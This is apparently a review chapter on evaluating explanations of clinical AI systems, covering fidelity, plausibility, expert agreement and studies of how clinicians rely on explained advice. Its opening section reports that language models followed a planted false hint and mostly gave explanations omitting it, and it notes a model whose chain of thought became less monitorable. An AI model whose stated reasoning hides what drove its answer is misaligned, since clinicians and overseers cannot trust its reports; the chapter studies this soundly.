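*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial language models from 2025 (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5) on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model listed up to five reasoning steps, each supported by an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and ran the model again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

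They interpret this as likely evidence of low fidelity, but not proof. This caution is necessary because, as with the either-condition alarm, if a question gives two findings that each point to the same diagnosis, removing one will change nothing, even though the model used both. Removing passages one at a time therefore gives only a lower limit on how many mattered, as Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge.

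In their tests, removing passages probably did slightly more harm than good, since accuracy over all questions fell by 1 to 5 percentage points when passages were missing. They report that removals improved predictions more often than they harmed them, which would suggest that the cited evidence was making predictions worse. But they calculate the improvement rate only over questions that a model had first got wrong, and there were just 8 of these for ChatGPT-5 and 14 for Claude.

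The clearest result came from Afolabi and colleagues, who added a line to the question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanation mentioned the hint in about half of these trials, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. Because the evaluators had added the hint themselves, they knew what had changed the answer, and most of the explanations omitted it. A clinician would see a fluent medical argument for a wrong answer and could not tell that a stray remark in the referral letter had produced it.

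*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of existing instruments, calls fidelity the clearest gap in the field and this study the closest thing to a solution. It notes that nobody has yet tested the fidelity of clinical reasoning on free-text answers or on patients followed over time. Newer models have been released since the study, but they are not necessarily better in this respect. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become less monitorable.

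*Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of medical models that read both images and text, identifies deference as a confounding factor in tests that edit the trace. When an evaluator inserts an altered argument and the answer changes, the model may be relying on its reasoning, or it may be going along with whatever text it receives, as the models did with the false hints. The study proposes controlling where the inserted text comes from. If a model changes its answer as readily in response to an argument from another source as to an edited version of its own, the change is evidence of suggestibility and does not support the claim that the trace is faithful.

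## Agreement with domain knowledge

Fidelity tests require access to the model and time to run it on altered inputs. A doctor looking at a heat map during a clinic has neither, but she can compare the map with what she knows about the disease. She is then judging the explanation's plausibility, which is how well it agrees with what domain experts believe should matter. Those beliefs come from domain knowledge, which is what practitioners know about their field's causes, norms and working conditions. A chest physician, for example, knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous (a cause), which patients she should admit under the guidelines (a norm) and which ones her hospital sends straight to intensive care (a working condition).

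Researchers define plausibility in slightly different ways. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) defines it as users' assessment of how well an explanation agrees with their prior knowledge of the task. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines it as how convincing the explanation is to humans. The second definition is looser because a fluent paragraph can convince someone who didn't already know which factors should matter.

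An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. The table gives an example of each combination for pneumonia models.

| | Experts find it plausible | Experts find it implausible |
|---|---|---|
| **True of the model** | A heat map highlights a cloudy patch of lung, and the model did use that patch | A feature attribution shows that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk, and the model did learn this |
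| **False of the model** | A written explanation cites a cloudy patch of lung, but the model used a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray | A heat map highlights the ribs and collarbones, but the model used the cloudy patch |

If the model used the label, the explanation that cites the cloudy patch is dangerous because nobody would have a reason to check it. The heat map of ribs is also false, but a radiologist would probably ignore it or complain about it.

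Some designs are prone to produce plausible but false explanations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes a model whose second component writes justifications and is trained on explanations written by people. This component learns what a good justification looks like, but nothing guarantees that its text describes the first component's computation. According to the same paper, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences.

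### Measuring agreement

The most direct way to measure plausibility is to ask experts for ratings. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, describe a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans and classified the tumours as high or low grade. For each scan, they also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the area highlighted on a heat map matched their clinical judgement. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* instead splits the judgement into separate ratings of relevance to the clinical task, coherence and actionability. It advises against using the total as a measure of quality, because each rating covers something different, and recommends asking several experts, since their reasoning varies.

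It takes less work to compare the model's ranking of features with guidelines or published findings. Padmanabhan and colleagues built two models of coronary artery disease, and both gave high importance to the type of chest pain and the slope of one segment of the heart's electrical trace. Cardiologists regard both features as fundamental. But Padmanabhan and colleagues didn't test their models on separate patients, and they caution that agreement between the two rankings is not evidence of how well either model would predict for new patients.

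For images, evaluators usually measure overlap. An expert outlines the region that should matter, and the evaluator divides the area that the expert's region and the highlighted region share by the total area that they cover together:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|E\cap H|}{|E\cup H|}$$

Suppose the expert's region *E* has 100 pixels, the highlighted region *H* has 80, and they share 60. Together they cover 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so the overlap is 60/120 = 0.5.

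Very different heat maps can get the same score. One that highlights only 50 pixels, all inside the expert's region, also scores 0.5, as does one that highlights 200 pixels and includes the whole region. In the original example, the 20 highlighted pixels outside the expert's region could border the lesion or cover a hospital label without changing the score. The score also depends on how bright the evaluator decides a pixel must be to count as highlighted. A higher score does not always mean that people understand more. Jin and colleagues argue that a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 may not help, because too much ambiguity remains about what the map shows.

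Many developers don't measure plausibility. *A Review of Evaluation Approaches for Explainable AI With Applications in Cardiology* reports that 37% of the teams behind the cardiac AI studies it examined compared explanations with results in the literature, 11% asked clinicians, 11% used proxies or statistical analysis, and 43% did not assess the explanations (the figures total 102%). The problem seems to be wider than cardiology. In *Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?*, a talk at a Dagstuhl computer science seminar, Stumpf complained that many explanation studies include no evaluation with humans and that researchers lack consistent measures for it.

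Comparing explanations with the literature is better than nothing, but it can't replace clinicians. Published risk factors describe populations, whereas a clinician can notice that a factor makes no sense for a particular patient.

### From a plausible explanation to a safe model

People who treat plausibility as evidence of safety usually rely on three premises, often without stating them:

1. Experts know which factors should matter.
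2. The explanation shows which factors the model used.
3. A model that uses the right factors will behave safely.

Experts know many of the factors that should matter, but they disagree and their knowledge is incomplete. *Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) discusses a model that Chinese researchers built to predict, from brain scans and a few clinical details, whether patients with disorders of consciousness would recover within a year. Eight patients in the validation data regained consciousness even though doctors had scored them below 7 for signs of consciousness, the threshold below which families could legally withdraw life support. The model correctly predicted seven of these recoveries. If doctors had judged the model by whether its reasons matched their own, they might well have marked it down in the cases where its predictions were most useful.

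Explanations sometimes point to factors that are not yet part of domain knowledge. *FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of recommendations for medical imaging, cites a study of a model that predicts from tissue slides whether a breast tumour has oestrogen receptors. Heat maps highlighted the shapes of cell nuclei and of the surrounding supportive tissue as potential markers. A pathologist can't tell from existing knowledge whether such a marker is a discovery or an artefact of the data, so researchers have to test it in another study.

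An explanation's plausibility, or agreement with domain knowledge, is no substitute for testing its fidelity, or whether it shows which factors the model used. An overlap score compares the region an expert marked with the region the explanation highlights, and calculating it does not involve the model. Jin and colleagues use a causal diagram to argue formally that, once the explanation is fixed, its plausibility and fidelity scores are independent of each other. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, warns that visual inspection cannot distinguish an explanation that depends on the model from simple edge detection. An edge detector traces outlines in the image, including those of tumours, whatever the model does.

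A model can use the right factors and still behave unsafely, because it may use them in the wrong way. For example, a sepsis model might rely heavily on blood pressure but interpret a dangerous fall as a sign of lower risk. A breast density model might base its output on the dense tissue but misjudge how much of it there is. A model can also use a factor correctly until conditions change. If a laboratory starts to report a blood test in different units, the predictions may become badly wrong while the list of important factors looks as sensible as before. Similarly, a heat map centred on a pedestrian at noon is poor evidence of how the detector will perform at dusk.

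### Asthma and the hospital label

Despite these problems, domain knowledge can catch faults that accuracy tests miss. The standard example is the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective, which Padmanabhan and colleagues take from 2015 work by Caruana and colleagues. A physician would object to this pattern at once, but a statistician without medical training would have no reason to, because the extra care given to patients with asthma had made it real.

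She could do so only if the explanation showed the direction of the effect. Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that a feature importance score shows how much a variable contributes to the predictions, but not whether higher values raise or lower the risk. A plain importance ranking would list asthma as a major factor in pneumonia, as a physician would expect. The ranking would be true and plausible but would hide the fault.

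Finding the cause also requires knowing how the hospital treats asthma patients. That knowledge suggests where else to look, because any other illness for which patients get extra care could distort the model in the same way. If the care only weakened the link between an illness and complications, without reversing it, the explanation would show a modest increase in risk, and probably nobody would object.

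The X-ray case needs a different kind of knowledge. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite Zech and colleagues (2018), who showed that a pneumonia detector relied on artefacts specific to particular hospitals instead of signs of disease. If one hospital has more pneumonia patients than another, anything that identifies the hospital will help the model predict pneumonia. When the artefact is a label in the corner of the image, a radiologist who sees a heat map highlight an area outside the lungs will know that something is wrong. But a scanner might leave a faint texture across the whole image, and a heat map could then cover the lungs and look reasonable even though the model is relying on the texture.

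The explanation method must also reveal the artefact, and many methods don't do so reliably. Jin and colleagues describe a test by Sun and colleagues of six methods on a model that identifies enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. Only two of the methods scored well at detecting a misleading signal that the researchers knew was present. Jin and colleagues also cite a study by Adebayo and colleagues, in which three forms of explanation, tested on five image tasks, identified misleading signals only some of the time. A radiologist who sees nothing suspicious in a heat map therefore has little reason to conclude that the model hasn't learned a shortcut.

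### The case against plausibility as a criterion

Jin and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanation methods. They compare an explanation method to a telescope, which people should judge by whether it shows what is there. An explanation method should show the model's decision process. A plausibility score mixes the quality of the model with the quality of the method. If a developer keeps the same model and picks the method that gives the most plausible explanations, the explanations for wrong predictions will become more convincing along with the rest. Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation for a wrong prediction misleading.

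They also prove a limit on what such a method can achieve. Let *a*<sub>M</sub> be the model's accuracy, *a*<sub>H</sub> the doctor's accuracy on her own, and *p* the probability that she accepts the model's suggestion. If the plausibility of the explanations has nothing to do with whether the model is right, then neither does her acceptance. In the simplest case, where her own accuracy is the same whether or not the model is right, the accuracy of the pair is

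$$a_{\text{team}}=p\,a_M+(1-p)\,a_H$$

If a doctor accepts a model's suggestions regardless of their quality, the pair's accuracy is a weighted average of the model's and her own, so it can't exceed the better of the two. In an invented example, the model is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%. If she accepts 70% of suggestions regardless of quality, the pair is right 87% of the time, and the hospital would do better to use the model alone. If explanations for wrong predictions look worse, she might instead accept 95% of the correct suggestions and only 30% of the wrong ones. She then accepts a correct suggestion in 85.5% of cases and uses her own judgement in another 11.5%, where she is right 80% of the time. The pair's accuracy is 94.7%, better than either achieves alone. The improvement comes from the difference in plausibility between explanations for right and wrong predictions,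 not from their average plausibility.

The evidence on whether plausibility differs between correct and incorrect predictions is discouraging but not uniform. In earlier work on two medical imaging tasks, Jin and colleagues found no statistical difference. When they tested 16 post-hoc methods on grading brain tumours, they found correlations of around 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the model's decision. The proof requires complete independence, so with a correlation of that size the explanations could still help somewhat, although many would be misleading.

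Other researchers want to keep plausibility as a criterion. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, includes it because it makes explanations easier to accept and interpret. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024) likewise groups it with understandability and clinical utility as part of whether an explanation is acceptable to clinicians. Acceptance may be a sensible goal in product design, but it is an advantage for safety only when the model's output deserves to be accepted. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) similarly treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, because a person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct.

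*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) offers a better defence. It argues that plausibility helps people make sense of an explanation and is therefore a prerequisite for understanding it. Jin and colleagues give a counterexample in which a model recognises a bee by the flowers around it. A heat map alone leaves people unsure which feature the model used, but adding a caption that names the flowers makes this clear, even though nobody would accept flowers as a distinguishing mark of bees. This seems to refute the claim as stated. However, the caption works only for readers who know what flowers are, so a weaker claim still holds, that an explanation may have to use familiar concepts even if it doesn't reach a familiar conclusion.

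Interviews in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) support the weaker version. Users could not make sense of technical explanations, even correct ones, and asked for concrete examples and explanations linked to the care context. The paper proposes putting this contextual plausibility ahead of exhaustive detail about the algorithm where appropriate. However, one of the AI experts interviewed warned that a false explanation may be "more fatal" in critical medical applications.

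*Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for medical imaging from the US Food and Drug Administration that does not represent the agency's policy, recommends testing plausibility and fidelity independently. This is sound advice, but the order of the tests matters. The framework lists consistency first, then plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. An evaluator who applied the tests in this order and stopped at the first failure would discard the true explanation that asthma lowered the predicted risk before testing its fidelity.

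### When an expert disagrees with an explanation

Explanations may be more useful when they are implausible. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) warns researchers not to avoid implausible explanations, and holds that these are the really useful ones. An explanation gives an expert a reason to look further only when it surprises her rather than matching what she already believed.

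Disagreement does not show where the fault is. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, cites Gilpin and colleagues' observation that an unreasonable explanation may come from a flaw in either the model or the explanation method. The expert could also be wrong, as with the patients who unexpectedly recovered consciousness, or may have misread the explanation.

In *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, oncologists talked through their reactions to predictions of cancer relapse. The system supported its scores with examples of other patients. In a complex case, some oncologists questioned the score because the "influential example" had very different clinical features from the patient. They may have found a real fault, or they may have misread the example, since a training case can strongly influence a model without resembling the patient.

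Testing the explanation first makes sense because it takes the least effort. If altering the feature changes the output in the way the explanation implies, the explanation is probably right about the model. The team can then look for the pattern in the training data and ask people who know the working conditions how it arose. They should consider that the model may have discovered something only after they have found no fault there. Jin and colleagues accept this use of plausibility and propose checking how well implausible explanations correlate with known faults, such as biased features, before anyone relies on them as a warning.

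This approach is more promising for developers than for a clinician deciding about one patient. If explanations for right and wrong predictions are equally plausible, as Jin and colleagues found in the two imaging tasks, a clinician cannot use the plausibility of a heat map to judge whether a prediction is correct. A developer can look across thousands of cases, and if the heat maps for one label keep highlighting the same corner of the image, that pattern is worth investigating even if all of those predictions are correct.

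### What experts ask of an explanation

In a Delphi study, researchers ask experts for their opinions in several rounds and revise the questions between rounds. Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI*, used this method to establish what an explanation is in health AI and what makes it good. They drafted their questions from a review of 61 papers and invited 135 people. The 39 who took part were clinicians and other users, AI developers, and a smaller group of theorists, such as psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. Twenty-five answered the first round, 32 the second, and 18 both.

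In the first round, participants objected to a single definition because an explanation depends on who needs it and why. A more abstract version did better in the second round, when 69% rated their agreement at 5 or 6 out of 7. Kyrimi and colleagues then used the comments to write the final definition, which the panel did not vote on. In short, it defines an explanation as a tool that helps a user understand how a model works, what it is for and why it produced a particular output.

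Participants also rated 18 attributes of a good explanation. Kyrimi and colleagues classed an attribute as important and critical if at least 80% of participants gave it 5 or more out of 7. Nine attributes qualified:

| Attribute | Share rating it 5 to 7 | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose aware | 97% | Fits the purpose for which someone wants it |
| Comprehensible | 94% | Is clear to its users |
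| Informative | 94% | Closes the gap in the user's knowledge |
| User aware | 91% | Fits the user's needs and abilities |
| Domain aware | 91% | Uses the relevant terms of the field |
| Communicates uncertainty | 91% | Shows how certain the prediction is |
| Context aware | 88% | Is relevant to the decision |
| Faithful | 84% | Matches how the system maps inputs to outputs |
| Objective | 81% | Leaves little room for subjective interpretation |

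The list does not include agreement with what experts believe. The closest attribute, domain awareness, concerns vocabulary, so an explanation could satisfy it while contradicting experts, for example by stating in correct medical language that asthma protects against pneumonia. Kyrimi and colleagues class nine of the attributes as desirable but not essential, including robustness and causal information. Many of the developers commented that causal explanations are not always feasible for non-causal models, and Kyrimi and colleagues suggest treating causality as critical wherever it can be achieved.

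The order of the attributes deserves little weight because the second round had only 32 participants. The gap between purpose awareness and fidelity was four people, and two more votes would have moved robustness into the top group. Most participants had also worked on explainable AI for two to six years, so their views may differ from those of an ordinary ward doctor.

Nyrup and Robinson's explanatory pragmatism gives a philosophical reason to consider purpose first. They treat an explanation as an act of communication that is good to the extent that it lets its audience draw the inferences they need for their purpose. An evaluator should therefore ask who the audience is, why they need an explanation, which inferences they have to draw, what information would let them do so, and who will supply it.

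They give the example of a sepsis tool that Sendak and colleagues built and deployed. Clinicians wanted to know which data the model used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. They weren't interested in what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment was the same whatever the cause. An explanation listing medically correct causes would have been plausible but of little use to them.

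The explanation of the asthma model passes the same test. A physician who learns that the model treats asthma as protective can infer that she shouldn't send an asthma patient home just because the risk score is low. The explanation is good for her purpose because it conflicts with what she knows.

### Building domain knowledge into explanations

Developers can also supply domain knowledge in advance instead of leaving each user to provide it, for example through an ontology, a formal, machine-readable description of a field's concepts and how they relate. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (Chari, 2024) develops an ontology of explanations themselves. It covers 15 types and records which questions each type can answer and what it must contain.

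Chari also built a system that connects explanations to medical guidelines. A model predicts the risk of chronic kidney disease, and post-hoc methods identify the features that mattered to the prediction. The system answers questions about those features with passages from the American Diabetes Association's 2021 guidelines. Chari showed a prototype to a panel of clinicians. Themes in the interviews included clinical value, actionability, and connections to patient data and outside medical knowledge.

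Guideline passages can help a clinician decide what to do about a risk factor, but they describe the disease, not the model. If a feature attribution shows that a diagnosis mattered and the passage beside it explains how that condition damages the kidneys, a reader may assume that the model's prediction reflects that mechanism, when the model may have learned the opposite, as it did with asthma. Keeping the attribution and the passage visibly separate in the display would reduce this risk.

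Expert-defined concepts bring domain knowledge closer to the model's computation. A heat map shows a pathologist which pixels mattered, but she thinks in terms of structures such as glands. Nyrup and Robinson describe work in which developers train an algorithm to recognise groups of pixels as glands, so that the explanation can refer to glands. *FUTURE-AI* similarly recommends using knowledge of anatomy to design interpretable models and involving clinicians early in the design. Developers can go further and make the model compute its diagnosis only from such concepts. The pathologist can then test the explanation as well as read it. If she sees that the model has mistaken a fold in the tissue for a gland, she can correct the error and check whether the diagnosis changes.

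A component that developers call "gland" may also respond to the colour of the stain, so it needs to be tested on slides from other laboratories. A model restricted to concepts that pathologists have defined also can't use patterns they haven't noticed yet, such as the possible markers in the breast tumour study. Training a model to match experts' explanations can change the model itself as well as its explanations. For a safety-critical use, it may be worth giving up some accuracy for concepts that experts can check, but developers should measure how much they are giving up.

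## Effect on the decisions of expert users

An explanation may be true of the model and use concepts a radiologist knows, yet not improve her diagnoses. She may not look at it, or may take the presence of any explanation as a sign that the model is right. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to compare the decisions practitioners make with and without them.

### Appropriate reliance and its measures

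A practitioner can accept or reject an AI system's output, and the output can be right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on judging the prices of used cars, has a name for each combination:

| | Output is right | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person accepts it** | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence |
| **Person rejects it** | Detrimental override | Corrective override |

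Appropriate reliance is accepting an AI system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one.

Researchers score appropriate reliance in different ways. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* counts every final decision that matches the experts' answer. In a task with two possible answers, this is the same as the accuracy of the person and the system together. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it more strictly, as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A doctor who accepts every answer from a system that is right 95% of the time is 95% accurate but shows no such ability. The stricter definition matters more for safety, because the hospital has her check the answers to catch the other 5%.

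Two older measures are easier to collect. The switch fraction is how often people abandon their first answer for the system's. The weight of advice does the same job for numerical answers:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final answer}-\text{first answer}}{\text{advice}-\text{first answer}}$$

If a doctor plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, the system recommends 200 ml and she settles on 130 ml, the weight is 0.3. Both measures show how far the advice moved her but not whether it should have. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that appropriate reliance is harder to measure because evaluators have to look at good and bad outputs separately. They therefore need to know which outputs were bad, but in some fields, such as the treatment of sepsis, doctors have no agreed correct answer.

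Trust, satisfaction and a feeling of understanding also differ from an effect on decisions, and researchers usually measure them with questionnaires. For example, the Delphi panel members stated what they value in an explanation when they rated comprehensibility as critical, but nobody observed whether comprehensible explanations changed their decisions.

### A hundred cases

Explanations can make a system more dangerous even when they improve accuracy. In the following invented example, experts decide 100 cases with a system that is right in 80 of them. The experts decide correctly whenever they reject a wrong output and make an error whenever they reject a right one.

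| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 64 | 76 |
| Right outputs rejected | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 12 | 4 |
| **Correct decisions** | **76** | **80** |

Accuracy rises from 76% to 80%, but the experts now accept twice as many errors. If a needless rejection (perhaps an extra scan) does 1 unit of harm and an accepted error (perhaps a missed cancer) does 5, total harm rises from 8 × 5 + 16 = 56 without explanations to 16 × 5 + 4 = 84 with them. The explanations reduce total harm only if an accepted error is less than 1.5 times as harmful as a needless rejection, which is unlikely in most safety-critical work.

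The experts also become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones when they see explanations. Without explanations, they accept 80% of the right outputs and 40% of the wrong ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. With explanations, they accept more of both, 95% and 80%, and the gap shrinks to 15 points. Their accuracy is then no better than the system's own.

A researcher who tested only correct outputs would see acceptance rise from 80% to 95% and report a success, as would one who tested both correct and incorrect outputs but published only the overall accuracy. The example overstates the benefit of rejecting wrong outputs, since a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

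### Experiments with right and wrong advice

Jabbour and colleagues published one of the largest experiments with both kinds of advice in JAMA in 2023. Malcom and Smith describe it for the University of Michigan, where the team works, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the experiment, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without help, they were correct about 73% of the time. Half the participants were given an AI model's rating alone, and the other half were given the rating with a heat map of the chest X-ray.

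A reasonably accurate model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without a heat map and by 4.4 with one. The team also trained models to be biased, for example to predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. These models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. The heat maps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy, even though they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

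This result casts doubt on the idea that implausible explanations will alert experts to a faulty model. The explanation was implausible in just the way that should have alerted clinicians, but to recognise the fault they had to notice that the map highlighted bone, work out that the model was reading the patient's age from it, and conclude that age was driving the prediction. Malcom and Smith quote Jabbour as saying that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

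Experiments that use only correct advice make explanations look more helpful. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, analysed 222 physicians' diagnoses of six chest X-rays. The physicians received correct advice, with or without an annotation on the image. The annotation improved the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine physicians by 5.7%. The 3.4% improvement for radiologists was not statistically significant. The annotation showed where the disease was, which is not necessarily what a model would have used. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also used only correct advice, and acknowledges that agreeing with incorrect advice has different implications. Such experiments provide data for only the top half of the table of 100 cases.

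The choice of comparison also affects whether a study can isolate the effect of explanations. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted outcomes for lung cancer patients, first alone and then with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations. For one outcome, whether treatment would control the disease, accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, and sensitivity, the share of positive cases the physicians identified, rose from 72% to 87%. Specificity, the share of negative cases they identified, fell slightly. Because the physicians received the predictions and explanations together, the improvement could have come entirely from the predictions.

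The study of 35 neurosurgeons that Jin and colleagues describe separated the effect of the model's prediction from that of its explanation, a heat map. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, the neurosurgeons classified 82.5% of brain scans correctly alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and the heat map. Only the improvement from adding the prediction was statistically significant. The study was one of only eight, or 15.7% of those in the review, that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

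*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, cites a more favourable study, which gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. It found that explanations improved overall performance, counting both agreement with correct recommendations and rejection of incorrect ones. But the review lists that study among three in which reliance was sometimes associated with over-reliance, automation bias or confirmation bias, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short. Overall performance and over-reliance can increase together, as in the 100 cases.

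### Explanations written by a language model

The most encouraging recent result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026). They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without AI. The others received output from GPT-4, by then an old model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

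Radiologists who had the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group, 7.2 points more than those who had the plain diagnosis and 9.7 points more than those who had the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures on how often radiologists followed the model's diagnosis support a narrower conclusion. Each range below covers both correct and incorrect explanations. For the list, the figures refer to the first diagnosis.

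| Format | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed an incorrect diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists were far less likely to follow an incorrect diagnosis when shown step-by-step reasoning than when shown the list, but about as likely as when shown the plain diagnosis. Compared with the plain diagnosis, which had almost no explanation, the reasoning seems to have made them more willing to accept correct diagnoses without making them better at catching incorrect ones. This is still a benefit, and unlike in the invented example, over-reliance did not increase.

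It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the explanation. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised the share of its diagnoses that were correct to 80%, from 75% in the plain format, so the radiologists had better advice. Spitzer and colleagues tried to account for this in two ways. A regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct still favoured the step-by-step format. When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step format's advantage was no longer significant. They point out that this second check removes the cases in which the model's help made the most difference. It also leaves less data.

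Surprisingly, radiologists followed a correct diagnosis about as often when the reasoning given for it was incorrect (94% of the time) as when it was correct (91%). They may have been checking the diagnosis against the images and paying less attention to the reasoning.

The list produced poor results even though doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses, so a familiar format is not necessarily safe. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing five named options makes the list seem complete, and that doctors then stop looking for a sixth.

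### What doctors report and what they do

Interviews are a common way to decide which explanations to build. For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians from intensive care and emergency medicine. The clinicians repeatedly asked to see which features drove a prediction, so they could compare it with their own judgement and justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They also wanted to know how certain the model was and what information it lacked.

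*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested such a list of features with 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 16 patients with sepsis. There were four conditions: no extra information, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or the recommendation with a list of the most important features. Compared with no extra information, the recommendation alone moved the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour, and the recommendation with the explanation moved it by 85 ml an hour. The vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount with or without the explanation.

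Adding an explanation to the recommendation had almost no further effect on the doses doctors chose. They rated the explanation's usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and their ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained recommendations. Since nobody knows the best dose for these patients, the experiment can show how much the AI influenced doctors but not whether they relied on it appropriately.

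*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward, which had a mannequin, a monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients and prescribed before and after seeing an AI recommendation, which the researchers had invented. Four recommendations were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme under- or overdoses. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also includes cases in which the physician asked for a senior opinion.

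These results are good, but the experiment can't show that the explanations caused them. Every recommendation came with four explanations, so there was no group without them, and the extreme doses probably made the errors easier to spot, as Festor and colleagues acknowledge. The choice of measure also matters a lot, because the weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Researchers who had measured only that would have missed that the physicians could tell them apart.

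In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted how often physicians' gaze settled on each part of the room. Usable eye-tracking data were available for 19 physicians, half of the total. They fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, but with only 19 physicians, this difference could be due to chance. If physicians had been using the explanations to work out what was wrong, one would expect a clearer increase.

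The physicians nevertheless rated the explanations at 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness. Their ratings of the four explanation types did not correlate with how much they had looked at each. A developer relying on a satisfaction survey would have concluded that the explanations worked well.

Stated trust can also change without any change in accuracy. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung diseases using explanations presented as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The format affected their trust, workload and speed, but not their accuracy. They trusted highlighted text most, although the researchers had predicted they would trust it least. Average accuracy was above 95% whether the AI was more or less reliable, so a better format could have raised it only slightly.

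Confidence is also a poor measure of accuracy. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients, first alone, then with a recommended dose, and finally with the recommended dose and an explanation. The average difference from an expert panel's dose fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89, but the second drop was not statistically significant. Confidence rose from 7.2 out of 10 to 7.8 and then to 8.5. The senior clinicians became more confident even though their doses hardly improved, which could make them less likely to ask a colleague. The clinicians saw the same patients each time, at least a week apart, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

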